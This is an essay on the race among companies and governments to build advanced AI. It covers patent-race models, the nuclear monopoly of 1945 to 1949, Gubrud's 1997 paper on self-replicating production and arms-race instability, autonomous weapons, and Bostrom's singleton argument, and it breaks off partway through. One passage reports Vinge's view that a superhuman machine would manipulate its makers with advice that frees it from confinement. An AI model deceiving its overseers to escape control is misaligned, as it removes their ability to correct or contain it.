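# The Race to Build Advanced AI First, and Whether the Winner Would Take All

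## What it means to be first: ideas before 1997

The AI race is the competition among companies and among governments to build advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in it, and so are the governments of the United States and China. What they hope to build usually goes by one of two names. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a human can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans in nearly every field. (Since 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence", in two words, for AI in general, which is a much wider sense.)

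The statement that whoever builds advanced AI first will gain a permanent lead is often made, and it combines three claims: that being first is an advantage, that the advantage is total and lasting, and that the competitors believe this and act on it. Any of them can be true while the others are false. The belief alone is enough for a race, because two governments that both expect a total prize will hurry even if no such prize exists. Mark Gubrud held this view, and his 1997 paper on automated military production is an early landmark in the subject.

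Some of the vocabulary comes from business and some from the study of war. A first-mover advantage is a gain from arriving before rivals, whether or not it lasts. In a winner-take-all contest, the first or best competitor gets the whole prize. In a winner-take-most contest, the others get a little. An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up because the other does, with no agreed finish. Fear can sustain it even when there is no prize. A state that buys missiles to deter its neighbour gives the neighbour a reason to buy missiles too, and both end up less safe though neither meant to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

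### Pioneers and followers in business

The business literature on pioneers is the oldest body of evidence on whether being first pays. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed the theory and data and found three main sources of gain. The first is technological leadership: a firm that starts early has had more practice, so it makes its product more cheaply, and it may also hold the patent. The second is acquiring scarce assets, such as raw materials or good sites, before anyone else wants them. Walmart did this when it opened the first discount stores in small American towns. The third is switching costs: customers who have learned to use one product, or who simply trust it, need a good reason to change.

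Followers have advantages of their own. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching the public what the product is for. They can wait until it is clear which design works and whether anyone will buy it. A change in technology may let them enter the market in a way that the pioneer's experience does not cover. The pioneer may also be slow to adapt because its factories and habits suit old methods. Book Stacks Unlimited sold books online from 1992, three years before Amazon opened its site, but by 1996 Book Stacks' owner had sold the company to Barnes & Noble.

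It is harder to say how often pioneers come out ahead than the popularity of the phrase "first-mover advantage" suggests. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, the 1988 review both popularised the term and called for proof that the benefits existed. Many of the "pioneers" in the early studies were in fact followers that had entered after the real pioneer failed, and the studies largely ignored the risk of going bankrupt by being first. Both faults make going first look safer than it was, the first because it replaces failed pioneers in the sample with successful followers.

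### Why a prize for the first makes rivals hurry

Economists who study patent races take the prize as given and ask how the prospect of winning it affects the competitors beforehand. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each invest a sum in research. The sum determines the firm's rate of discovery, meaning its chance of making the invention in any short stretch of time if nobody has made it yet. The first firm to make the invention collects its whole value, and the rest collect nothing. If two firms have rates *h*₁ and *h*₂, the firm with rate *h*₁ wins with probability *h*₁/(*h*₁ + *h*₂), so a firm with one and a half times its rival's rate wins 60% of the time.

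In this model, each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores what its rivals lose when it raises its own chance of winning. With more rivals, each firm spends less, but the invention arrives sooner because more laboratories are looking for it. Too many firms also enter. Where very small research programmes are inefficient, firms keep entering until no expected profit is left. The conclusion that this spending and entry are wasteful assumes that the invention is worth no more to society than to the winner. If the public gains a great deal from having the invention early, some of the extra speed is desirable.

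Much of the incentive to race depends on the prize being all or nothing. If two firms compete for a market worth 100 and the first to finish takes all of it, a firm that would have come second gains 100 by speeding up enough to come first. If the same market instead splits 60 to 40, that firm gains only 20 from the same effort, because it would have received 40 anyway.

Firms seldom know that extra effort will put them ahead, so suppose that it only shifts the odds. The two firms start with a 50 percent chance each. If only one spends 5, its chance rises to 60 percent, but if both do, each stays at 50 percent. Their expected earnings are as follows.

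| | Prize divides 100/0 | Prize divides 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one speeds up | 55 for the faster, 40 for the slower | 47 for the faster, 48 for the slower |
| Both speed up | 45 each | 45 each |

When the winner takes the whole prize, each firm does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. It gets 55 instead of 50 if the other holds back, and 45 instead of 40 if the other speeds up. Both therefore speed up and end with 45, when each would have had 50 if neither had. If the market divides 60 to 40, a ten-point higher chance of winning is worth only 2, so neither firm would pay 5 for it. In this example, speeding up is worth the cost only if the winner gets more than 75 percent of the market, so a winner-take-most contest can also produce a race. The firms also have to decide before they know how the market will divide. If both expect the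 winner to take everything and the split turns out to be 60 to 40, both will have spent the 5 for nothing.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society. Research may be too fast and not risky enough, where risk means the uncertainty of a research project, not danger to outsiders. Under certain conditions, they add, a firm that already has a monopoly will find it worthwhile to act before possible challengers do and so keep its monopoly, which is one way an early advantage can last.

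In Loury's model, however, past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of success, so no firm can ever be ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let experience raise that chance, which changes the result considerably. Suppose that firm A starts slightly before firm B, and that the research would be profitable for one firm alone but not for two that both see it through. While both keep working, they gain experience at the same pace, so B never closes the gap. A is then the first to reach the point at which staying in is worthwhile whatever B does. At that moment B still faces a loss and has to give up. B can foresee this from the start, so it drops out on the first day. Even a tiny head start is therefore enough for A to win, although B might have been lucky and made the discovery first if it had stayed in.

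B stays in the contest because it has a chance to overtake A. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may come in stages, so that the firm that is behind can still be first to the preliminary invention on which the rest depends. Or the firms may see each other's efforts only after a delay, which gives B time to catch up before A can respond. In such cases, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm that falls far behind quits. A visible lead that nobody can overturn therefore tends to end a race, while firms tend to race hard when the prize is large and the lead is insecure or hidden.

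Economists now apply these models to AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The laboratories also hurry because they prefer earlier rewards and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. In the baseline case, these two motives account for less than a tenth of the pressure to go as fast as the laboratories do, and competition for the prize accounts for the rest. Gan set the strength of the competition to produce that speed, so the result shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race but does not measure its actual strength.

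### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States once had the kind of lead that people now expect from AI. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, used two against Japan that August, and was the only country with atomic bombs for the next four years. This advantage did not turn into lasting dominance. Even during those four years, it did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe and blockading West Berlin.

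The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Much of the explanation also applies to business pioneers. The bombing of Hiroshima had settled the largest uncertainty, which was whether such a weapon would work. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Americans had also tried to get control of a scarce asset first by buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Soviet prospectors found enough in central Asia and the occupied countries of eastern Europe. The Soviet leadership also gave the project whatever it asked for. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

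The United States did not use its lead while it had one, partly because it had very few bombs: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and about fifty in 1948. The Soviet army could also have answered an attack by overrunning western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned air offensive would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. There were also political reasons. A few officers and public figures argued for a preventive war, or at least for threatening one, but President Truman never adopted the idea, and a public that had just come out of a world war was unlikely to welcome it. In 1946 his government had instead proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but Moscow refused the terms. Historians disagree about how much each of these reasons mattered.

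One case cannot settle how much a lead in another technology would be worth, but it does show that a monopoly on a new weapon does not necessarily let its holder impose its will, and that the leader can badly misjudge how much time it has. The arms race that followed lasted for decades, and Gubrud drew on it in 1997.

### A machine that improves machines

The nuclear example may not carry over to thinking machines, because a thinking machine might help design the next one and an atomic bomb cannot. The British mathematician Irving John Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still,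 and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early.

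Good writes of mankind building the machine and does not discuss who would build it first. If there are rivals, whether the lead grows depends on how capability improves and how the lead is measured. Suppose two laboratories follow exactly the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability rises by the same amount every month, the gap between them stays the same. If capability doubles every six months, the gap widens but the leader is always twice as capable, with 4 against 2 at one time and 64 against 32 later. The leader pulls away in relative terms only if each doubling takes less time than the one before it. The lead is six months in all three cases, but the difference in capability it represents varies.

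Gan's calibration illustrates how steep the last case might be. In it, the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, lasts 18 months when the laboratories go at full speed. On Gan's index of capability, the first half of the distance takes about 15 of those months and the second half about 3. A rival on the same path but three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The comparison also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, whereas the Soviet Union learned from the American project when it built its bomb. A large gap in capability also isn't necessarily what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Showing that the gap would give the leader such an advantage requires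 a further argument about what a very capable machine could do to rivals who have armies, factories and machines of their own.

The idea that states might race to build such a machine appeared in fiction almost immediately. Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones in which American and Soviet defence computers link up and take control of both countries.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent successors, on ever shorter time scales. He allowed that this might never happen, for example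 if brains turned out to have far more computing power than most researchers assumed and computer hardware stopped improving before it caught up.

Vinge was sure that if the Singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that the advantage each advance in automation gives over competitors, "economic, military, even artistic", is so attractive that a law against such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. This argument holds even if the winner does not take all, as long as each step brings a small advantage and nobody trusts the others to stop. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

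Vinge was much less sure that the builders would benefit from it. Good had imagined a machine that people could use, provided it was docile. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not believe that its makers could confine it, since a mind that thought a million times faster than they did would sooner or later give them helpful advice that happened to set it free. If he was right, the country or company that built the machine first would not get the benefits it had raced for.

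## Gubrud's argument of 1997

Vinge worried that a superhuman machine would escape from the people who built it. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, cited Vinge's paper four years later, but he was more frightened that such machines might stay divided among hostile governments and fight each other, and that people would die in the crossfire. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, describes how this could happen even between countries with no quarrel, because each keeps armed forces within reach of the other.

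Gubrud wrote the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, when the United States had no serious rival and spent nearly as much on its armed forces as the rest of the world combined. Its military planners had nonetheless begun to write about "global peer competitors" that might emerge between 2005 and 2025, and they proposed to deal with them by staying ahead in technology. Gubrud thought the planners were wrong to assume, as people who imagine future wars have long tended to, that their own side would have superweapons the enemy couldn't match. The quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 had encouraged this assumption, but Iraq had older technology, a smaller force and no allies. Gubrud wanted to know how the new weapons would affect a confrontation between states of about equal strength.

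### Assemblers and general intelligence

Most of the paper concerns the assembler, a hypothetical machine of molecular size that would build products, including more assemblers, molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in the 1980s. A short section towards the end extends the argument to AI. Gubrud writes that information technology alone "may lead to essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers never work. His conference abstract also lists both self-copying machines and military production "fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence" as causes of instability between "rough equals".

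Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any phase of industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

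This is the earliest known use of the term, though the term did not spread from here. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for a book title in about 2002, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Somebody pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel a few years later.

### Why output would double

Gubrud started from the claim that people, more than materials or technology, limit how much industry can produce and how large a war can be. Even during the Cold War, workers and engineers who believed that the enemy was evil got tired, made mistakes and went home at night. Some resisted being sent into senseless wars or made to pay for futile arms races. A machine that could do their work would remove this limit. It would need no twenty-year education, and a government could have as many copies as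 its factories could build hardware for. Eventually the whole chain from the mine to the battlefield could run without people, and a government could order it into action "without delay or resistance".

If a production system needs no people, it can produce everything required for a second one, including the mining machines, machine tools, robots and computers. Gubrud concludes that full automation makes a system "by definition potentially self-replicating". One complex of factories builds another, the two build two more, and output keeps doubling until materials or energy run short.

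The doubling time depends on the technology. Gubrud suggested that assemblers could copy themselves in perhaps fifteen minutes. They could then multiply to the limits of the available materials within hours, build larger production machines and finish a complete arsenal in as little as a day. He expected early versions to be slower and to need special surroundings such as vats of fluid. He gave no figure for ordinary factories run by AI, saying only that their cycle would probably be much slower. In his argument, AI alone therefore produces exponential growth, but not the speed that makes the rest of the paper alarming.

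A state that starts late falls behind by a factor of two for every doubling it misses. Gubrud states this as a rough rule for assemblers, and it becomes a formula if both sides start with the same stock and double at the same rate:

force ratio = 2^(delay / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Delay | Doublings missed | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2 | 4 to 1 |
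| 10 years | 1 year | 0.1 | about 1.07 to 1 |

Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough to ensure that a surprise attack succeeds. By that standard, falling a year behind is dangerous if factories double every six months but hardly matters if they double every ten years.

The 16 to 1 advantage lasts only while both sides are growing. Once the leader runs out of materials and stops growing, a follower with as much to work with needs only four more doublings, or one hour, to catch up. Such a head start is worth most to a state that is willing to attack immediately, which is why Gubrud feared that a state with a temporary lead would feel forced to use it. Better machines can also cancel a head start. If the follower's assemblers double every twelve minutes and the leader's every fifteen, the follower makes up an hour's delay within four hours of starting.

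Materials that nobody owns are an exception. A state that reached the seabed or space first could claim more materials and keep growing after its rival had to stop. Gubrud expected both sides to try this unless they had already agreed on how to divide such places.

### Arms-race stability and crisis stability

Gubrud judged the danger by two tests that strategists had developed for nuclear weapons. The first, arms-race stability, depends on how much a country gains by speeding up. The race is stable if a rival will match the effort and a slight lead hardly changes the balance of power, because neither side then has much reason to hurry. It is unstable if a surge in the number of weapons, or a quicker move to the next generation of them, brings a significant advantage.

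Crisis stability concerns whether countries have reason to move first when war already looks possible. The first move might be to mobilise, move forces forward, seize some territory or attack outright. If the other side can cancel the gain by responding, neither has much reason to go first. But if the first move gives a lasting advantage in the fighting that follows, each side has to worry that the other is about to make it.

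The nuclear confrontation was fairly stable by both tests in its later decades. Another thousand missiles made little difference to a country that already had ten thousand warheads pointed at it, and a surprise attack could not destroy submarines that nobody could find. Gubrud argued that with self-copying production, an arms race between near equals would be unstable almost automatically, because the balance would depend heavily on who had started first. Restraint would also be hard to keep up. A country that could multiply its arsenal cheaply in a few days would have to keep choosing not to, and its neighbours would have to plan for what it could build as well as what it had.

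Gubrud argues that these weapons would undermine crisis stability. At sea and in orbit, no border keeps the two sides apart, so their machines would mingle. As their numbers grew, each machine would be closer to its nearest enemy and could hit it sooner. An attacker could send a coded order in advance so that all its machines struck at the same instant. The victim could program its machines to hit back, but word of the attack could travel no faster than light and would take time to process. The denser the two forces, the more the attacker would gain from surprise. Swarms of tiny sensors would also find the submarines on which nuclear retaliation depends.

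All this holds even if the two sides are exactly equal, but Gubrud did not expect them to be. A country with slightly worse technology might begin its build-up early and in secret, then feel it had to attack before its rival caught up. An established power might see a challenger growing quickly and attack while it was still ahead.

Gubrud took the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 as a warning. The worst moment came when long-range missiles were new and each side feared losing its air and missile bases with only minutes of notice. If President Kennedy had attacked Cuba at once, as his military advisers urged, the Soviet commander there would have been under standing orders to respond with tactical nuclear weapons. Both governments accepted only later, as common sense, that neither could win a nuclear war. Gubrud thought a faster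 succession of new weapons would probably lead to war before governments could make a similar adjustment.

Gubrud's case against crisis stability depends much more on assemblers than his case against arms-race stability does. Filling an ocean with miniature weapons takes an enormous number of very small machines, which AI running ordinary shipyards would not produce. AI could, however, shorten the time commanders have to decide, which became a main theme of his later work.

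### What states would fight over

Gubrud also thought the new technologies would give governments more to fight about. With assemblers, a country could make what it needed from local materials, so international trade would dwindle. Machines would also take over paid work. He predicted wage labour and global markets would "evaporate" as the basis of the world economy and admitted he did not know what would replace them.

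Trade gives countries a common interest in a stable world order. They would lose that interest just as many people had no work and little to look forward to, and demagogues could exploit those people's fears. The new machines would also make it possible to mine and build on a large scale in the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership is unsettled or disputed. Some governments would want to share these resources equally, and others would claim whatever they reached first. Gubrud thought this issue, more than any other, could turn even friendly democracies against one another. Countries that had lived by selling labour or raw materials would depend on the advanced ones for technology and might have to give political loyalty in return. He called the likely result a partial return to imperialism.

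Treder (2005) made a similar argument in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*. He believed that nuclear deterrence and economic interdependence between countries had together prevented a third world war, and that nanotechnology might soon weaken both.

If AI arrives without assemblers, only half of this economic argument applies. AI can take a worker's job, but a country full of robots still needs copper, oil and computer chips, and it will have to import some of them. Trade might even grow, which would preserve the common interest in peace. But a country that depends on foreign chips can be cut off from them, a cause of conflict that Gubrud's self-sufficient states would not have.

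### Several near equals and no winner

Gubrud did not expect one country to end up ruling the others, mainly because of the cost of getting ahead. Universities and companies all over the world were working on the steps towards assemblers, so the task would get easier for everyone with time. A country that wanted to finish well before the rest would have to do the hard parts itself, and each extra year of lead would cost more than the last. He estimated that even the United States would pay a great deal for a lead of a few years. For the same reason, countries that could not afford a crash programme might finish not far behind.

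He also doubted that governments would fund a very early start. The United States had built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one. Without such a threat, sceptics would probably prevail, and research would have to justify its funding by leading to products. An industry would then develop in several countries at once. A race would begin only when assemblers looked attainable within perhaps five years. He named the United States, Japan and Europe as the likely leaders and expected Russia, China, India and Israel to be among those that joined.

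If one country made the effort anyway and succeeded, it would have at most a few years to impose a world order that kept any competitor from arising, or it would face one later. Gubrud did not think leaders would impose such an order. Nuclear weapons would still deter them until the new technology was very refined. The leaders of a democracy would also be reluctant to attack a large country that had not provoked them, even one that had lost its nuclear weapons. While they hesitated, as the United States had between 1945 and 1949, their rivals would be catching up.

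Gubrud accepted that a large enough lead would be decisive, because a country that had one could probably disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties. He thought it implausible that any country would ever get so far ahead, but he expected rivals to fear it and do what they could to prevent it. This fear, he wrote, was "ultimately the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". Unlike firms in a patent race, which hurry because they want the prize, the states in Gubrud's argument would hurry even if none of them wanted to rule the world, because each would be afraid that another did.

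Gubrud's forecast that several countries would arrive at about the same time and with about the same strength is weaker for AI than for assemblers. The rising cost of an early start limits the lead in years, but if machines improve machines in the way Good described, even a short lead could mean a large gap in capability. Gubrud himself compared the approach to a technological singularity with falling into a black hole, where the front of a ship accelerates away from the back and tears the ship apart. He wrote that accelerating progress could widen the gaps between nations in the same way, but he did not explain how this fits with his forecast.

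### Remedies

Gubrud thought that arms control was still possible, because the most dangerous thing about the new weapons would be their quantity. Inspectors might never be able to verify a ban on assemblers or on particular designs, but they could verify that a country was not producing huge numbers of weapons or preparing the facilities to do so, provided that it let its treaty partners monitor its territory. He wanted governments to set up inspections early, since a weak system would break down in the first serious crisis. He also thought arms control would be politically difficult, because its only natural supporters are people who fear war, and they are fewest in quiet times, when agreement would be easiest.

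Gubrud thought the most important new step was a treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming at objects in space from the ground. He also urged governments to settle the ownership of resources in space and under the sea before anyone could reach them. He thought nuclear disarmament should continue, although he had just argued that nuclear weapons might be stabilising. In the long run he saw no alternative to a single international security system. He did not want a world government that could turn into a tyranny. Countries would keep their own local laws but give up the right to defend themselves independently.

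The proposal for inspection suits factories better than it suits AI. A plant that builds thousands of drones is large and hard to hide, and so is a big data centre, but an improvement in software is easy to hide. Two countries could allow inspections of every weapons plant and still not know which had the better program for running them.

### Slow factories and nuclear weapons

Nobody has built an assembler, so the fifteen-minute doubling time has no support. Ordinary production doubles far more slowly. An economy that grows by 7 percent a year, which is very fast for a large country, takes about ten years to double. Weapons production can grow much faster for a while. American aircraft output nearly doubled each year from 1940 to 1943, and at that pace a country one year behind produces about half as much. But the United States did this by converting car plants and hiring millions of workers,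 and growth slowed sharply in 1944. A fully automated industry would not run out of workers, so its growth would depend on how quickly it could build more mines, power stations and chip factories. Estimates of that speed come from the debate of the past few years.

Existing weapons also reduce the effect of a late start. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of existing forces. Each begins automated production with one unit and doubles it every six months, but one starts a year late. Two years after the leader's start, the leader has 16 new units and the other country has 4, but their totals are 116 and 104. The leader doesn't have an overall advantage of about 3 to 1 until five years after it starts. The slower country therefore has several years to notice what is happening and speed up, find allies or negotiate. If production doubled every fifteen minutes, the same ten doublings would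 take two and a half hours.

AI programs, unlike factories, can be copied in minutes. Gubrud emphasized this, but he also recognized that each copy needs hardware, which somebody has to manufacture. A country with spare computers could multiply its AI programmers and analysts very quickly, but would then have to wait for more chips. The formula may therefore apply for a short time to work that machines do entirely on computers, such as breaking into an enemy's networks, even when it hardly applies to tanks and ships.

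Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle. Gubrud conceded that a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities does not need to match the attacker's army, so a force ratio of 4 to 1, or even 16 to 1, might change nothing. He described several ways around this. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population in days, vast numbers of interceptors could wear down a missile attack, and insect-sized devices could creep into enemy bases and disable the warheads. All of these rely on assemblers, and Gubrud pointed out that they also assume the victim does not advance while the attacker does.

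A threatened country would more likely add warheads and hide them better. Gubrud estimated that any of the larger nuclear powers, including China and India, could reach tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade using existing technology. That would delay the point at which anyone could disarm them, but it would also mean another nuclear arms race. Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence without assemblers is still in dispute.

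Gubrud preferred that assemblers come before advanced AI, because people might then have time to understand what it means for factories to copy themselves. If advanced AI came first, he thought, it could help to design assemblers, and the step from breakthrough to mass production would probably be too quick to control. AI is now far ahead of assemblers, so his warning about a sudden change applies to any fast manufacturing method that AI might eventually invent, though nobody knows whether such a method exists.

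Gubrud's claim about fear depends the least on assemblers, because governments act on what they think a rival might achieve. They should still be somewhat less afraid if factories grow slowly, since a country that can watch its rival's plants expand has time to respond. Advances in software are harder to watch, so governments have more reason to fear that a rival has a hidden lead.

### From assemblers to killer robots

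Most of Gubrud's later writing concerns autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human intervention, but his interest in them began before the 1997 paper. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he traces it to 1988, when an American naval air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Human error seems to have been the main cause, but the crew had also relied too much on a complex automated system under time pressure. Gubrud was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, working on proposals for nanotechnology arms control. One of his first ideas was to ban machines from deciding to kill. He hoped that a ban most people would not want to break could also obstruct the arms race.

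In 2004 Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann called for a ban on "killer robots". In 2009 Altmann helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and a year later Gubrud proposed human control as its basic principle. He explained his reasons in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a 2012 essay for the committee. Many opponents of autonomous weapons argued that machines could never follow the laws of war, which require soldiers to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Gubrud considered this a weak foundation for a ban, because people often fail at the same tasks and machines might get better at them. He wanted governments to declare a new principle, that machines shall not decide to kill, whether or not existing law implied it. He made an exception for systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, where people cannot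 react in time.

These weapons need no general intelligence, so Gubrud could now describe an arms race that had already begun. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, Gubrud (2013) blamed the growing American use of drones since 2001 for a "fast-paced robot arms race" with severe consequences for nuclear arms control. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article of the same title, he wrote that people were reviving many Cold War claims to justify this race (Gubrud, 2014).

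His 2016 essay applies the central point of 1997 to autonomous weapons. Supporters of these weapons said they would revolutionise war and that no nation could risk letting its enemies have a monopoly on them. Gubrud replied that even if this was exaggerated, the belief could drive an arms race. He noted that Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, wanted to leap a generation ahead of Russia and China but admitted that America had no monopoly on information technology, which commercial markets were driving. Work also worried that if adversaries fielded fully autonomous weapons, the United States might have to hand over authority to machines because people could not keep up.

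Gubrud's main fear was now an accidental war. In several Cold War crises, one or two people had decided not to escalate. Automated forces built in secret by hostile teams might react to each other in ways nobody intended, and might already be fighting by the time someone identified a false alarm. This is the old problem of crisis stability, and fast software alone could cause it, without an ocean full of miniature weapons. His colleague Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer took up the problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They drew on lessons from the Cold War and remarked that the legal and ethical questions had received far more systematic attention than the threat to peace.

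A ban also needs a definition. A US Defense Department directive of 2012 required senior officials to approve autonomous weapons but exempted most "semi-autonomous" ones, meaning those intended to attack only targets that a person has selected. Gubrud (2015) objected that a person could make the selection before the weapon began its search. The Pentagon classed a new anti-ship missile as semi-autonomous although it could hunt for an enemy fleet and pick out one ship with no human in contact. Gubrud proposed to call a system autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention, and then to list the exceptions that a treaty would allow. He argued that hunter-killer weapons should be illegal or, failing that, strictly limited in number and abilities to reduce their effect on "arms race and crisis stability". Encrypted records of each decision to fire could show that a person had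 made it.

Governments have not agreed to such a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says armed forces already use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. But it says the limits on where these weapons may be used, and against which targets, are loosening, and it wants new binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban in July 2026, according to Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* (2026), which adds that the United States, Russia and Israel have resisted negotiating one.

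The phrase "human control" is itself in dispute. A South Korean opinion column, OhmyNews' *"AI라고 말하는 사람은 적"이라는 트럼프, 사태가 심각하다* (2026), reports that at UN expert talks in September 2026 the American delegation sought to change "human control and judgment" to "control and human judgment", and that the final document uses the American wording. The columnist fears that a mechanical procedure could now count as control. In 2016 Gubrud made a related complaint about the Pentagon's directive, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment" where he wanted human control, and did not explain what those levels were.

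## A decisive lead and the first models of a race, 1998 to 2022

Gubrud thought it implausible that one country would get far enough ahead in the new technologies to disarm the rest. Over the next two decades, a small group of philosophers, economists and computer scientists took up the same question for AI, and some of them concluded the opposite. They also built the first mathematical models of how developers behave when each wants to finish first.

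### One authority at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to the outcome that Gubrud had doubted, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else.

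Bostrom saw advantages in such an order. One, for which he cited Gubrud, is that a singleton has nobody to race against, whereas independent states can fall into an arms race that none of them wants. He drew a second advantage from a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which rival space colonists burn up resources unless some authority restrains them. The great disadvantage is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilisation. It has none of the neighbours that might overtake a badly run state, take in its emigrants or set it a better example. With good enough surveillance it might also last for ever. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

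Countries could create one by treaty, without any race. A single project could also create one by making a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and using its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up. People who expect the AI race to have a single, permanent winner have this second route in mind.

### The length of the takeoff and the length of the lead

Bostrom worked out the second route in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project would first need a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient for "complete world domination". He treated it as a separate question whether the project would then use that advantage to suppress competitors and form a singleton.

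His argument compares the length of the takeoff, which in the book ends only when a machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined, with the first project's lead over the second. Suppose the lead is six months. If the takeoff lasts four weeks, the first project finishes about five months before the second reaches human-level AI and starts its own takeoff. If the takeoff lasts six years at an even pace, the second project has covered eleven-twelfths of the distance when the first one finishes, so it is nearly as capable, and other projects are probably close behind.

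To estimate how long a lead might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military reasons or for prestige.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
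| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb apparently ends in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a full fusion weapon, because its 1953 device was only partly a fusion weapon. The missile dates seem to refer to deployment, since the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile as early as 1957.

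Bostrom concluded that the leader in a technology race is typically a few months to a few years ahead. A fast takeoff would be shorter than that lead and a slow one longer, so he expected a fast takeoff to leave one project alone at the front and a slow one to leave several. Followers often had help from spies and published research, and knowing that the technology could be built encouraged them. Mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison to AI because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew the two central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, some years before academics found them in 1976 and 1978.

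None of these leads gave its holder control of the other side, including the 49 months in which only the United States had the bomb. For AI to be different, the same number of months must be worth far more. Bostrom's reason for expecting this is that the takeoff may speed up as it goes. He wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of improving the system

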